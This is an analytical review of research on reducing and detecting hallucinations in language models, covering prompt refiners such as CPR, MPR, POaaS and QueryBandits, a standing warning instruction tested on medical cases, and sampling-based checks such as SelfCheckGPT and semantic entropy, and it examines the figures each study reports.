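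Lower perplexity did not go with better facts in ordinary text either. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Wikipedia articles, with and without a privacy method that adds noise during training. On science topics, the private version often had lower perplexity, but an automatic fact-checker supported 53.6% of its claims, against 56.1% for the non-private version. The difference in accuracy is small, and the study compares two models rather than several descriptions from one model.

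Ranking by perplexity can still remove garbled text, which tends to score badly, but it doesn't check facts. Neither do the papers' other tests of the descriptions, which use a judge model to score relevance (how well a description fits the prompt) and coherence (how logically it reads). In the CPR paper, fine-tuning raised Llama-2's relevance score from 63.4 to 80.5 out of 100. However, a false description such as "GAMs are neural networks" could score well on both relevance and coherence. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later added a guard that removes unsupported statements before they reach the prompt.

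### CPR on 8,000 search queries

Both papers measure the target model's answers with three scores. CPR's come from GPT-3 as the judge model and MPR's from GPT-3.5-turbo.

- **Hallucination Index (HI)** runs from 0, for an answer that is completely factual, to 1, for one that is entirely fabricated. Lower is better.
- **Content Quality Score (CQS)** runs from 0 to 1 and covers relevance, coherence and overall value. Higher is better.
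- **Win rate (WR)** is the share of cases in which the judge prefers the answer to the refined prompt over the answer to the original.

HI is a grade for each answer, so an average of 0.5 does not mean that half of the answers contain a hallucination.

Shim and colleagues tested CPR on 8,000 queries from a dataset of questions typed into WikiAnswers, a question-and-answer site. Faruqui and Das (2018) introduced the dataset in *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions*. Five people judged whether each query was well-formed, and its score is the share who said yes. The CPR test used queries that scored below 0.5, which means at most two of the five people judged them well-formed.

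To be well-formed, a query had to be grammatical, correctly spelled and phrased as an explicit question. Clarity was not a criterion, and "Population of owls just in north america?" scored zero although its meaning is obvious. Only about 6% of queries in the full dataset contained misspellings. CPR's test therefore mostly measures the effect of rewriting fragments and clumsy sentences as proper questions, and provides much less evidence about ambiguous terms like "GAM".

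The target models were Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5. The table shows averages over the seven refiners with complete results.

| Target model | Prompt | HI | CQS | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Original | 0.51 | 0.38 | |
| | Corrected | 0.27 | 0.61 | 69% |
| | Corrected, with descriptions | 0.15 | 0.68 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.16 | 0.51 | |
| | Corrected | 0.10 | 0.67 | 74% |
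| | Corrected, with descriptions | 0.06 | 0.76 | 92% |

Every refiner improved all three scores. Adding descriptions helped more than correction alone, though the size of the gain varied widely. With Llama-2 as the target, descriptions lowered HI from 0.35 to 0.17 when Gemma was the refiner, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 when Phi-3 was. The paper's main claim, a win rate above 90%, holds for six of the seven refiners with GPT-3.5 but only one with Llama-2.

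These effects are very large for a method that looks nothing up. When Llama-2 refined prompts for itself, HI fell from 0.51 to 0.13, although the refiner had the same basic knowledge as the target. This may be partly because, as Shim and colleagues explain, small models often have the necessary information but fail to produce it without enough context. But when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased factual questions and scored the responses against known answers, average accuracy hardly changed. Some of CPR's improvement may therefore come from qualities that the judge scores highly rather than from more correct facts.

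The paper tested two more refiners, Phi-3.5 mini and Llama-3.2, but their results are incomplete. Their win rates are all zero, as are all their scores with GPT-3.5 as the target. These zeros are almost certainly placeholders for missing results, since taken literally they would mean that the answers contained no hallucinations but lost every comparison. Both models also have zeros for the relevance and coherence of their descriptions after fine-tuning. Their remaining scores are identical with and without descriptions, so at least one set was probably copied.

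CPR helped the stronger target model less in absolute terms, because its HI of 0.16 left little room for improvement. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. Current models can usually interpret a clumsy query correctly without help, so CPR should help less with such queries today.

### MPR on four datasets with inserted errors

The MPR paper uses the same collection of search queries and adds three question-answering datasets: GSM8K, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). The researchers damaged the prompts at three levels, which they call stages of sabotage. The table gives averages over six refiners for the question-answering datasets.

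| Dataset | Score | No refinement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | HI | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | CQS | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| SQuAD | HI | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| | CQS | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Natural Questions | HI | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| | CQS | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

MPR lowered HI at every level of damage on all three datasets, but the table shows smaller reductions at high levels than at low ones. The reduction shrinks from 0.42 at the low level to 0.23 at the high level on SQuAD, and from 0.37 to 0.18 on Natural Questions. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the effect as particularly notable at high levels of damage.

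The text may still be defensible, because each dataset has only one baseline, which isn't tied to a level of damage. If heavily damaged prompts produce worse answers than lightly damaged ones, a fair baseline for the high level would have a higher HI, and MPR's improvement there would be larger than it looks. Showing this would require a separate baseline for each level. Without those, the table supports only the weaker conclusion that answers get worse as damage increases, even after refinement.

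The CQS results are less favorable. At the high level, all six refiners score below the unrefined baseline on both SQuAD and Natural Questions. The judge rated these answers as more factual than the baseline answers but worse overall. Intent drift could produce this pattern, because an answer to the wrong question can be true but less relevant. The missing baselines leave this uncertain, since heavy damage might have lowered the quality of unrefined answers even more.

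The paper also states that win rates consistently exceed 85%. On the three question-answering datasets, only 18 of the 54 do, and the lowest is 75%. The averages printed in the tables are 78% for GSM8K, 81% for SQuAD and 83% for Natural Questions. The last two are wrong, because the individual results average 83% for SQuAD and 86% for Natural Questions.

The win rates are also hard to interpret because the tables give the unrefined baselines win rates of 72% on GSM8K, 76% on SQuAD and 74% on Natural Questions. An unrefined prompt cannot win 76% of comparisons with itself, so the baselines must have been compared with something else. If the refined prompts were compared with the same thing, MPR's advantage is much smaller than its win rates suggest. At the high level on SQuAD, two refiners would do slightly worse than no refinement, at 75% against 76%.

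The choice of refiner affects win rates more than HI. On SQuAD at the low level, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 have HI scores of 0.32 and 0.34, but win rates of 89% and 78%. Similarly, in CPR's results, refiner size makes little difference to HI and more to quality and win rate. Someone who mainly wants fewer fabricated statements might therefore need only a very small refiner, if HI measures them accurately.

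### Which parts of MPR matter

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it gets. The MPR paper reports one with Llama-3.2 as the refiner.

| Version | HI | CQS | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 0.30 | 0.65 | |
| Full MPR | 0.14 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Without descriptions | 0.20 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Without multi-stage correction | 0.24 | 0.74 | 86% |
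| Without repeated ranking | 0.21 | 0.75 | 87% |

The baseline HI of 0.30 is far below the values of 0.67 to 0.84 in the main tables, so this table is useful only for comparing versions with each other. Removing correction worsens all three scores the most. It raises HI by 0.10, while removing the descriptions raises it by 0.06. Correction also mattered most in CPR's results with Llama-2 as the target, where it accounted for about two thirds of the total fall in HI.

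Descriptions without repeated ranking did slightly worse than no descriptions, with an HI of 0.21 against 0.20 and a lower CQS and win rate. The differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. If they are real, adding background to a prompt helps only when the system selects it well. Selecting by perplexity seems to have worked well enough in this experiment, perhaps because it removed rambling or garbled descriptions, but it does not protect against a fluent description that is wrong.

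## How can a system decide which prompts to change and which to leave alone?

CPR and MPR add text to every prompt they receive. This risks causing the target model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly. In the paraphrasing experiments, rewrites did this about as often as they corrected a wrong answer. Two newer methods are more selective. POaaS (Prompt Optimization as a Service) scores each prompt with simple rules and returns good ones unchanged. QueryBandits learns by trial and error which kind of rewrite suits which kind of question. A system can also avoid the decision by giving the model the same short instruction every time, such as permission to say "I don't know".

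### How POaaS scores a prompt

Shim and colleagues designed POaaS for small models that run on phones and other devices. It computes four scores between 0 and 1 by counting words and matching patterns, without calling a language model. A higher score is better for all of them except the typo score. The last column shows how the rules apply to the earlier example, "explain how GAM is traind".

| Score | What changes it | Example |
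|---|---|---|
| Typos | Starts at 0. Adds 0.04 per misspelling (up to eight), and 0.05 to 0.08 each for a missing question mark, odd capitalization or many very short words | 0.04 |
| Completeness | Starts at 1. Loses 0.25 below five words or 0.15 below ten, and 0.10 each for lacking words such as "explain" and for vague templates such as "tell me about X" | 0.85 |
| Fluency | Starts at 1. Loses 0.25 below three words, 0.15 for repeated phrases, 0.10 for a longer text that starts in lower case | 1.00 |
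| Clarity | Starts at 1. Loses 0.15 for repetitive vocabulary, 0.10 for opening with a word like "it", 0.08 above 200 words | 1.00 |

If $t$, $c$, $f$ and $r$ are the scores for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity, the overall quality of the prompt is

$$q = 1 - \max\big(t,\ [0.70-c]_+,\ [0.80-f]_+,\ [0.70-r]_+\big)$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only the worst fault counts. In the example, completeness, fluency and clarity are all above their thresholds and contribute nothing, so $q = 1 - 0.04 = 0.96$. POaaS skips a prompt when $q$ is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20, so it sends this one to the target model as it stands. A statistician asking about generalized additive models keeps the right term. A student who meant "GAN" gets no help.

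When POaaS doesn't skip a prompt, it can call three specialists, each a LoRA adapter on a Llama model. If the typo score is above 0.30, it calls the Cleaner, which corrects spelling and grammar. If completeness is below 0.70, it calls the Fact-Adder, which writes up to three short facts, or "NONE" if it has no reliable ones. If fluency is below 0.80, it calls the Paraphraser.

These thresholds make POaaS more cautious than its description suggests. The penalties for completeness can total at most 0.45, which leaves a score of 0.55 and contributes 0.15 to the formula. Fluency can contribute at most 0.05 and clarity 0.03. None of them can bring $q$ down to 0.75, so POaaS skips any prompt with a typo score below 0.20, even one as vague as "Tell me about history". This is a serious gap, because vagueness was the feature of wording most strongly linked to wrong answers in the large GPT-4o study.

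### Guards against intent drift

POaaS checks every proposed edit before accepting it. One check measures drift, defined as 1 minus the similarity of the old and new prompts. Similarity is a weighted average of three text comparisons. The table shows two possible edits, one that replaces "GAM" with "GAN" in "explain how GAM is trained" and one that only corrects "traind" in the original example.

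| Part of the similarity score | Weight | "GAM" to "GAN" | "traind" to "trained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters that match in order | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Shared three-character sequences and word pairs | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Shared words, with little weight on words like "is" | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Drift | | 0.23 | 0.17 |

For a clean prompt, drift is capped at 0.15 for the Cleaner, 0.08 for the Paraphraser, and 0.18 overall. The Cleaner's cap loosens as typos increase. The check therefore rejects the change to "GAN", as the statistician needs, but it also rejects the harmless spelling correction. In a 20-word prompt, replacing "GAM" with "GAN" gives a drift of only about 0.07, which is within every cap. Drift is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed because it measures how much of the text has changed.

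POaaS also checks whether an edit keeps the prompt's numbers, quotations, web addresses and pairs of capitalized words. If fewer than 80% of these remain, it raises the drift score. This would usually protect a name like "Marie Curie", but not "GAM", which is a single word. An edit could also remove one number from a prompt with six without raising the score.

The final prompt can be at most 2.4 times as long as the original, counted in characters. The GAM example has 25 characters, so the result could have up to 60, which leaves room for one very short sentence of background. The cap allows the least added text for short prompts, which are the ones the Fact-Adder is meant to help.

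In addition to comparing text, POaaS uses a guard model to check each specialist's output and reject edits that add content, drop a condition or change the meaning. A further filter removes added facts that give away the answer. If every edit fails, POaaS returns the original prompt. The guard model could in principle catch a change from "GAM" to "GAN" in a long prompt, but only if it can identify both as real terms that the user might have meant.

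### What POaaS gained

Shim and colleagues tested POaaS on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used three tests of reasoning and three of factuality, with 500 examples from each. GPT-5 judged whether each answer on the factuality tests contained a hallucination, and the factuality score is the percentage of answers without one. The table also includes three search-based prompt optimizers, which work differently from POaaS.

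| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B factuality | 8B accuracy | 8B factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.7 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 51.9 |
| POaaS | 66.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 | 53.3 |
| EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 43.6 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OPRO | 57.5 | 42.7 | 63.5 | 49.8 |
| PromptWizard | 48.8 | 41.3 | 54.9 | 48.1 |

POaaS improved all six test scores on both models, though the gains are small enough that chance could account for some of them. About half of the smaller model's gain in factuality came from FActScore, a test that asks for short biographies, where the model's score rose from 16.6 to 22.0.

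The gains were larger on damaged prompts. When the researchers deleted 15% of the words at random, the smaller model's accuracy on the reasoning tests fell from 63.7% to 40.2%. POaaS raised it to 47.6%, recovering a little under a third of the loss. It raised the larger model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.8%. Replacing 15% of the words with unrelated ones did less damage, and POaaS then raised accuracy by 5.8 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger.

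An ablation shows which specialists produced the gains. These are the smaller model's accuracy scores with 10% of words deleted or replaced.

| Version | Clean prompts | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.7 | 45.8 | 54.6 |
| Full POaaS | 66.0 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Cleaner only | 63.9 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| Paraphraser only | 65.0 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Fact-Adder only | 65.6 | 46.2 | 55.0 |

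Cleaning accounts for most of the improvement on damaged prompts and does almost nothing for clean ones, while the reverse is true of adding facts. This makes sense because a clean prompt has no errors to correct, but a small model may still lack useful background. The difference suggests that a system should choose the edit to suit the prompt.

The published rules do not explain these results. Every FActScore prompt has the form "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. These prompts contain no misspellings, so their typo scores should be about zero, and POaaS should skip them and leave the FActScore results unchanged. Deleting a word doesn't create a misspelling either, so POaaS should also have skipped most of the damaged prompts. Yet it called an average of 1.4 specialists per prompt. Either the experiments used different settings from the published ones, or the typo detector flags a lot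 of ordinary text. The results are evidence that light editing with guards can help small models, but we can't infer much from them about whether this skipping rule works.

### Search-based prompt optimizers

EvoPrompt, OPRO and PromptWizard search in advance for one good instruction and attach it to every question of a given type, without looking at each user's prompt. EvoPrompt keeps a population of candidate instructions, mutates and combines them, and retains the best. OPRO shows a language model the earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. PromptWizard has a model write, criticize and revise instructions.

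All three made both Llama models worse on every test. The largest loss was on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where PromptWizard cut the smaller model's accuracy from 42.2% to 10.4%. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. A single instruction may fit GSM8K's similar arithmetic problems much better than BBH's unrelated tasks. The automatic scoring may also have marked some correct BBH answers wrong because of their format.

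Shim and colleagues blame the length of the instructions, which added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to each prompt. Length can't be the whole explanation, because EvoPrompt added the most text and did the least harm. The setup probably matters just as much. The researchers required the same small model to write the instructions, judge them and answer the questions, since a phone may have no access to a larger one. These methods were designed for large models and have worked well on them, so the experiment shows only that they transfer badly to small ones.

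### How QueryBandits learns to choose a rewrite

POaaS relies on thresholds that its designers set by hand, while QueryBandits, from Cho and colleagues at JPMorgan, learns its choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best so far. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets information before each play, and the best machine may depend on it.

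QueryBandits chooses among five kinds of rewrite: paraphrasing, simplifying, resolving vague references, adding detail, and defining technical terms. It bases the choice on 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it contains rare words, a negation or a superlative. GPT-4o labels these features and rewrites the question, and another version of GPT-4o answers it.

The best-performing learner uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each rewrite $a$ it has a weight for every feature, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights for the features that are present. The learner is unsure of the weights, so it keeps a probability distribution over them, with mean $\mu_a$ and spread $\Sigma_a$. For a question with feature list $x$, it draws one set of weights at random for each rewrite and picks the rewrite with the highest prediction:

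$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, x^\top \tilde{\theta}_a, \qquad \tilde{\theta}_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_a, \Sigma_a)$$

Suppose a question contains rare words and needs specialist knowledge. If the learner draws weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for expanding the question, the predicted reward is 0.8. If it draws 0.4 and 0.1 for simplifying, the predicted reward is 0.5, so it expands the question. If the answer is bad, the learner lowers its weights for expanding and slightly narrows their spread. The weights for a rarely tried rewrite have a wide spread, so the learner occasionally draws high ones and tries that rewrite again.

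The reward compares the answer with a known correct one:

$$r = 0.6\,s_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{fuzzy}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{BLEU}}$$

Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer correct and 0 if not. The other two terms measure how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's. A correct answer in different words might score 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for a reward of 0.77. A wrong answer in very similar words might score 0, 0.9 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.35. The overlap terms give the learner a more gradual signal than the judge's score alone.

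Every term requires a reference answer, so the system can learn only from questions whose answers are already known, and a chatbot's users don't supply those answers. A company could train the system on a test set before deploying it, but it would have to hope that what the system learned also applies to users' questions.

### What the 87.5% win rate means

The main result is a win rate of 87.5% over leaving the question unchanged, where a win means that the rewritten question earned a strictly higher reward than the original. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, repeats this figure and adds accuracy results. Average accuracy over 16 test settings rose from 68.1% to 76.6%.

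The two results are far apart because a win doesn't require correcting a mistake. If the model was already right on about 68% of questions, rewriting could correct a wrong answer on at most 32%. At least 55% of all questions must therefore have counted as wins because the new answer's wording was closer to the reference, even though the original answer was already correct. The 8.5-point rise in accuracy is the better measure of how much rewriting reduced false answers.

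Even that rise is hard to attribute to a good choice of rewrite. The researchers also tested learners without access to the features. Such a learner cannot match the rewrite to the question, so its expected accuracy on a dataset cannot exceed that of the best single rewrite. Yet one of them, EXP3, beat the best fixed rewrite in all 16 settings. It averaged 75.6%, compared with 68.9% for the best fixed rewrite in each setting. With about 1,050 questions per setting, chance can't explain a gap this consistent.

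The figures for regret are also inconsistent. Regret is the difference between the reward the system got and the reward the best rewrite would have earned. In one table, the contextual learner's total regret is 136, far below the 226 for leaving questions alone. In another, its average regret per question is 0.160, slightly above the 0.144 for leaving them alone. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher average to trying out rewrites, but that should raise regret in both tables. The learners and the fixed rewrites may not have been scored on the same questions or in the same way. Until someone resolves the inconsistency, the comparison between learners is safer evidence. Using the features raised the accuracy of Thompson sampling from 72.2% to 76.6%, but this version beat EXP3, which ignores them, by only one point.

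Another difficulty is that a rewrite can settle an ambiguity in a way the user didn't intend. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o was asked how many integers lie between 6 and 74/5 and answered eight. After QueryBandits added explicit bounds to the question, the model gave the reference answer, nine. Since 74/5 is 14.8, there are eight integers if 6 is excluded and nine if it is included. The original answer was reasonable for an ambiguous question, and the rewrite helped by settling the ambiguity in a way that matched the reference answer. If a user had meant to exclude 6, the same rewrite would have been intent drift.

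### Why fixed rewrites often did harm

The researchers also applied each rewrite to every question. For each rewrite, the table gives the average accuracy, the win rate, the feature with the lowest learned weight, and the explanation that Cho and colleagues suggest.

| Rewrite | Accuracy | Win rate | Worst feature | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | | | |
| Paraphrase | 68.2% | 44.9% | Presupposition | New wording breaks an implied assumption |
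| Simplify | 68.2% | 50.1% | Superlative | The comparison gets lost |
| Resolve references | 66.1% | 42.4% | Word with several meanings | The rewriter picks the wrong sense |
| Define terms | 65.8% | 38.2% | Nested clauses | Definitions make the sentence harder to follow |
| Expand | 61.9% | 27.2% | Ambiguity | There is no detail to build on, so additions are noise |

The learned weights are correlations and the reasons are guesses, but the overall pattern is clear. Rewrites that keep the content made no difference on average, which fits the earlier paraphrasing experiments. Rewrites that add or resolve something made answers worse. Expansion was especially harmful on short multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 71.7% to 56.1% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Accuracy hardly changed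 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The Fact-Adder in POaaS, which helped on clean prompts, supplies background about the subject, while expansion makes the question itself more specific. Expansion can therefore make a question that was already fine narrower than the user intended. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction between the two results.

The later paper's rewriting instructions do guard against this. The rewriter must not invent missing details, and should insert a marker such as "[TIMEFRAME]" or "[DEFINE: TERM]" where it is unsure. This would prevent a silent change from "GAM" to "GAN". But the target model then receives a question with an unfilled marker in it, which may be one reason why expansion did so badly. The marker would be more useful as a signal to ask the user.

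### When the best choice is to do nothing

In the main experiment, QueryBandits had to rewrite every question and chose only how to do it, with the unchanged questions serving as the baseline. In a separate test, the researchers used the benchmark questions in their original wording and added the option of leaving them unchanged. The learner soon chose that option almost every time.

Cho and colleagues think GPT-4o had memorized the questions during training, so any new wording took away an advantage. They therefore built the main test from reworded questions. They kept a question only if GPT-4o answered the original correctly but failed on one to three of five rewordings, and then used one of the rewordings as the user's question.

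Memorization is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Benchmark questions are usually well written and may need no help. The researchers may also have kept the requirement that GPT-4o must answer the original question correctly, though the paper is unclear on this. If they did, no rewrite could have scored higher than the original.

The selection also makes the main results hard to apply to ordinary use. The test used only questions that GPT-4o could answer in some wording and that were known to be sensitive to wording. Real questions include many that the model would answer correctly without rewriting and many that it would get wrong however they were phrased. Rewriting can only harm answers in the first group and usually can't help those in the second, so the average gain should be smaller.

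A system could also use a separate classifier, such as HalluciBot from Watson and colleagues, to decide when to rewrite a prompt. HalluciBot predicts whether a question is likely to lead to a hallucination, but a classifier that chooses well would have to predict whether a rewrite would help.

### One instruction for every prompt

A system that adds the same standing instruction to every prompt doesn't have to decide which prompts to change. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of such an instruction in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*. They wrote 300 short patient descriptions, which physicians checked, and put an invented detail in each, such as a laboratory test or disease that doesn't exist. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model accepted the detail and elaborated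 on it.

Six models responded to the cases with their usual settings, with a mitigating prompt, and at a temperature of zero. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the mitigating prompt as a short warning. With the usual settings, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to almost 83%, according to Medical Economics (2025). The warning cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model's most likely response is to go along with the invented detail.

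These reductions are much larger than those POaaS achieved, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The clinical cases all contain a false premise, and a warning suits them well because it leaves the target model to find the false detail. POaaS doesn't score prompts for truth, so it would rate these well-written descriptions highly.

Every case in the study contained an invented detail, so the study couldn't measure how often the warning led a model to flag a real but rare disease as possibly invented. A hospital would need to know that before adding the warning to every prompt, since most of the details doctors enter are true.

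Newer models may respond more strongly to a warning. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with GPT-5. A summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, gives GPT-5's hallucination rate as 65% without the mitigating prompt and just under 8% with it. On those figures, GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o by default, but the warning reduced its hallucinations much more.

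None of these experiments isolates the effect of permission to say "I don't know". In the POaaS tests, one part of HalluLens already told the model to say it did not know if it could not verify that something existed, and other parts warned it not to invent facts. POaaS still raised the smaller model's HalluLens score from 48.8% to 52.0%, so the instruction hadn't removed all the errors that editing could prevent. There was no run without the instruction for comparison.

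The instruction would probably reduce both wrong and right answers, as Kalai and colleagues found in their abstention test. A test that counts only hallucinations would then reward a model for declining questions it could have answered. A fair test would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, with and without the instruction, and would include some questions the model usually answers correctly.

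## How does checking an answer against repeated samples work?

A simple way to check a model's answer is to ask it the same question several more times. Details that the model has learned well should come up again, while details it has made up should change from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to score each sentence of the answer. The method needs no database and no access to the model's internals, so it works with any chatbot. Its main weakness is that it can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. It also only detects errors, so a system that uses it still needs a way to handle the sentences it flags.

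### Scoring a sentence against the samples

SelfCheckGPT starts with a main answer, the one the user would see. It then samples several more answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. It compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample and gives that sentence a score, where a high score suggests a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to make this comparison.

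| Variant | What makes a sentence's score high |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | A program that measures similarity of meaning finds no close match for the sentence in the samples. |
| Question answering | Multiple-choice questions about the sentence get different answers from the samples than from the main answer. |
| n-gram | The sentence contains a word that rarely occurs in the samples. |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | A small classifier finds that the samples contradict the sentence. |
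| Prompt | A language model, asked whether each sample supports the sentence, answers "No". |

The prompt variant worked best. If $x_i^n$ is 0 when the model finds that sample $n$ supports sentence $i$, 1 when it finds that it doesn't, and 0.5 when it gives any other reply, the score over $N$ samples is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

The NLI variant uses the same average but replaces $x_i^n$ with the classifier's probability that the sample contradicts the sentence.

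Suppose a user asks "What is a GAM?" and the main answer contains the three sentences below. The system draws five samples. The third describes generative adversarial networks, and the other four describe generalized additive models.

| Sentence in the main answer | Supported by samples 1 to 5? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A GAM is a generalized additive model. | Yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 0.2 |
| It trains a generator against a discriminator. | No, no, yes, no, no | 0.8 |
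| Hastie and Tibshirani introduced it in the 1980s. | No, yes, no, no, no | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the second sentence, which is false, and the third, which is true. The third scores badly because only one sample mentions who introduced the method, and the prompt variant counts a sample that omits a claim as not supporting it. The NLI variant should do better here because it tests for contradiction, but it also handles omissions poorly. Although its classifier has a "neutral" category for them, the formula ignores that category and divides the probability between support and contradiction.

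### The original experiment

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 short Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about individual people, and drew 20 samples for each. Human annotators judged 40% of the articles' 1,908 sentences entirely false, 33% partly false and 27% accurate. The researchers compared SelfCheckGPT with two baselines that use token probabilities, one taking them from GPT-3 itself and the other from running a different model, LLaMA, on GPT-3's text.

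The first two columns of scores in the table give the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The last column shows how closely each method's scores for whole articles correlate with the human scores, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

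| Method | All false sentences | Entirely false sentences in partly accurate articles | Correlation for whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 73.0 | 29.7 | |
| GPT-3's probabilities (least likely token) | 87.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA's uncertainty (highest entropy) | 80.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
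| SelfCheckGPT, n-gram (single words) | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

The 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the sentences contained errors and flagging sentences at random would already score 73.0. The middle column shows a harder test, on which even the best variant has an average precision of only about one half, though some of the flags counted as mistakes are on partly false sentences. GPT-3's own probabilities were also better than three of the five variants at finding false sentences, and they require no extra samples.

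Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the prompt variant's correlation fell only from 78.3 to 76.5. Real evidence helped more than extra samples. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score on the harder test from 53.2 to 65.3.

### Voting on the final answer

Self-consistency decoding has a similar name and also samples repeatedly, but it chooses an answer instead of checking one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model work through a problem step by step many times. Their system ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer:

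$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$, and the sum counts how many of the $m$ samples end in answer $a$. If five samples end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 14, the system returns 18. If the main answer had been 26, SelfCheckGPT would have scored it 0.8 without replacing it.

With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Voting can correct an error as long as the right answer is the most common one, but it only works if a program can tell which final answers match. A biography has no single final answer, so a system must break it into separate claims before voting.

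### Grouping samples by meaning

Two samples can use different words for the same fact, and a method that compares wording will then report disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by sorting the samples into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The simplest version of semantic entropy then depends only on how many samples fall into each group:

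$$SE = -\sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of samples in group $i$ and $M$ is the total. One example in the paper is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. If three of five samples give G12C and two give G12D, the semantic entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4)$, or about 0.67. Five samples that all mean G12C score zero, however differently they word it. Five different answers score $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

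Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy calculated without grouping averaged 0.691. The grouping can be too strict, though. When some samples gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the method treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct one.

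Semantic entropy was designed for short answers. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers had a model split each one into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This avoids the problem with the Hastie and Tibshirani sentence, because every sample has to address the claim.

### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

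Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. If all five samples had said that a GAM contains a discriminator, SelfCheckGPT would have given the false sentence a score of 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all matched the model's main answer in meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for these errors. Such low scores follow almost automatically from the definition, because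 the researchers selected these errors for perfect agreement and right answers sometimes vary.

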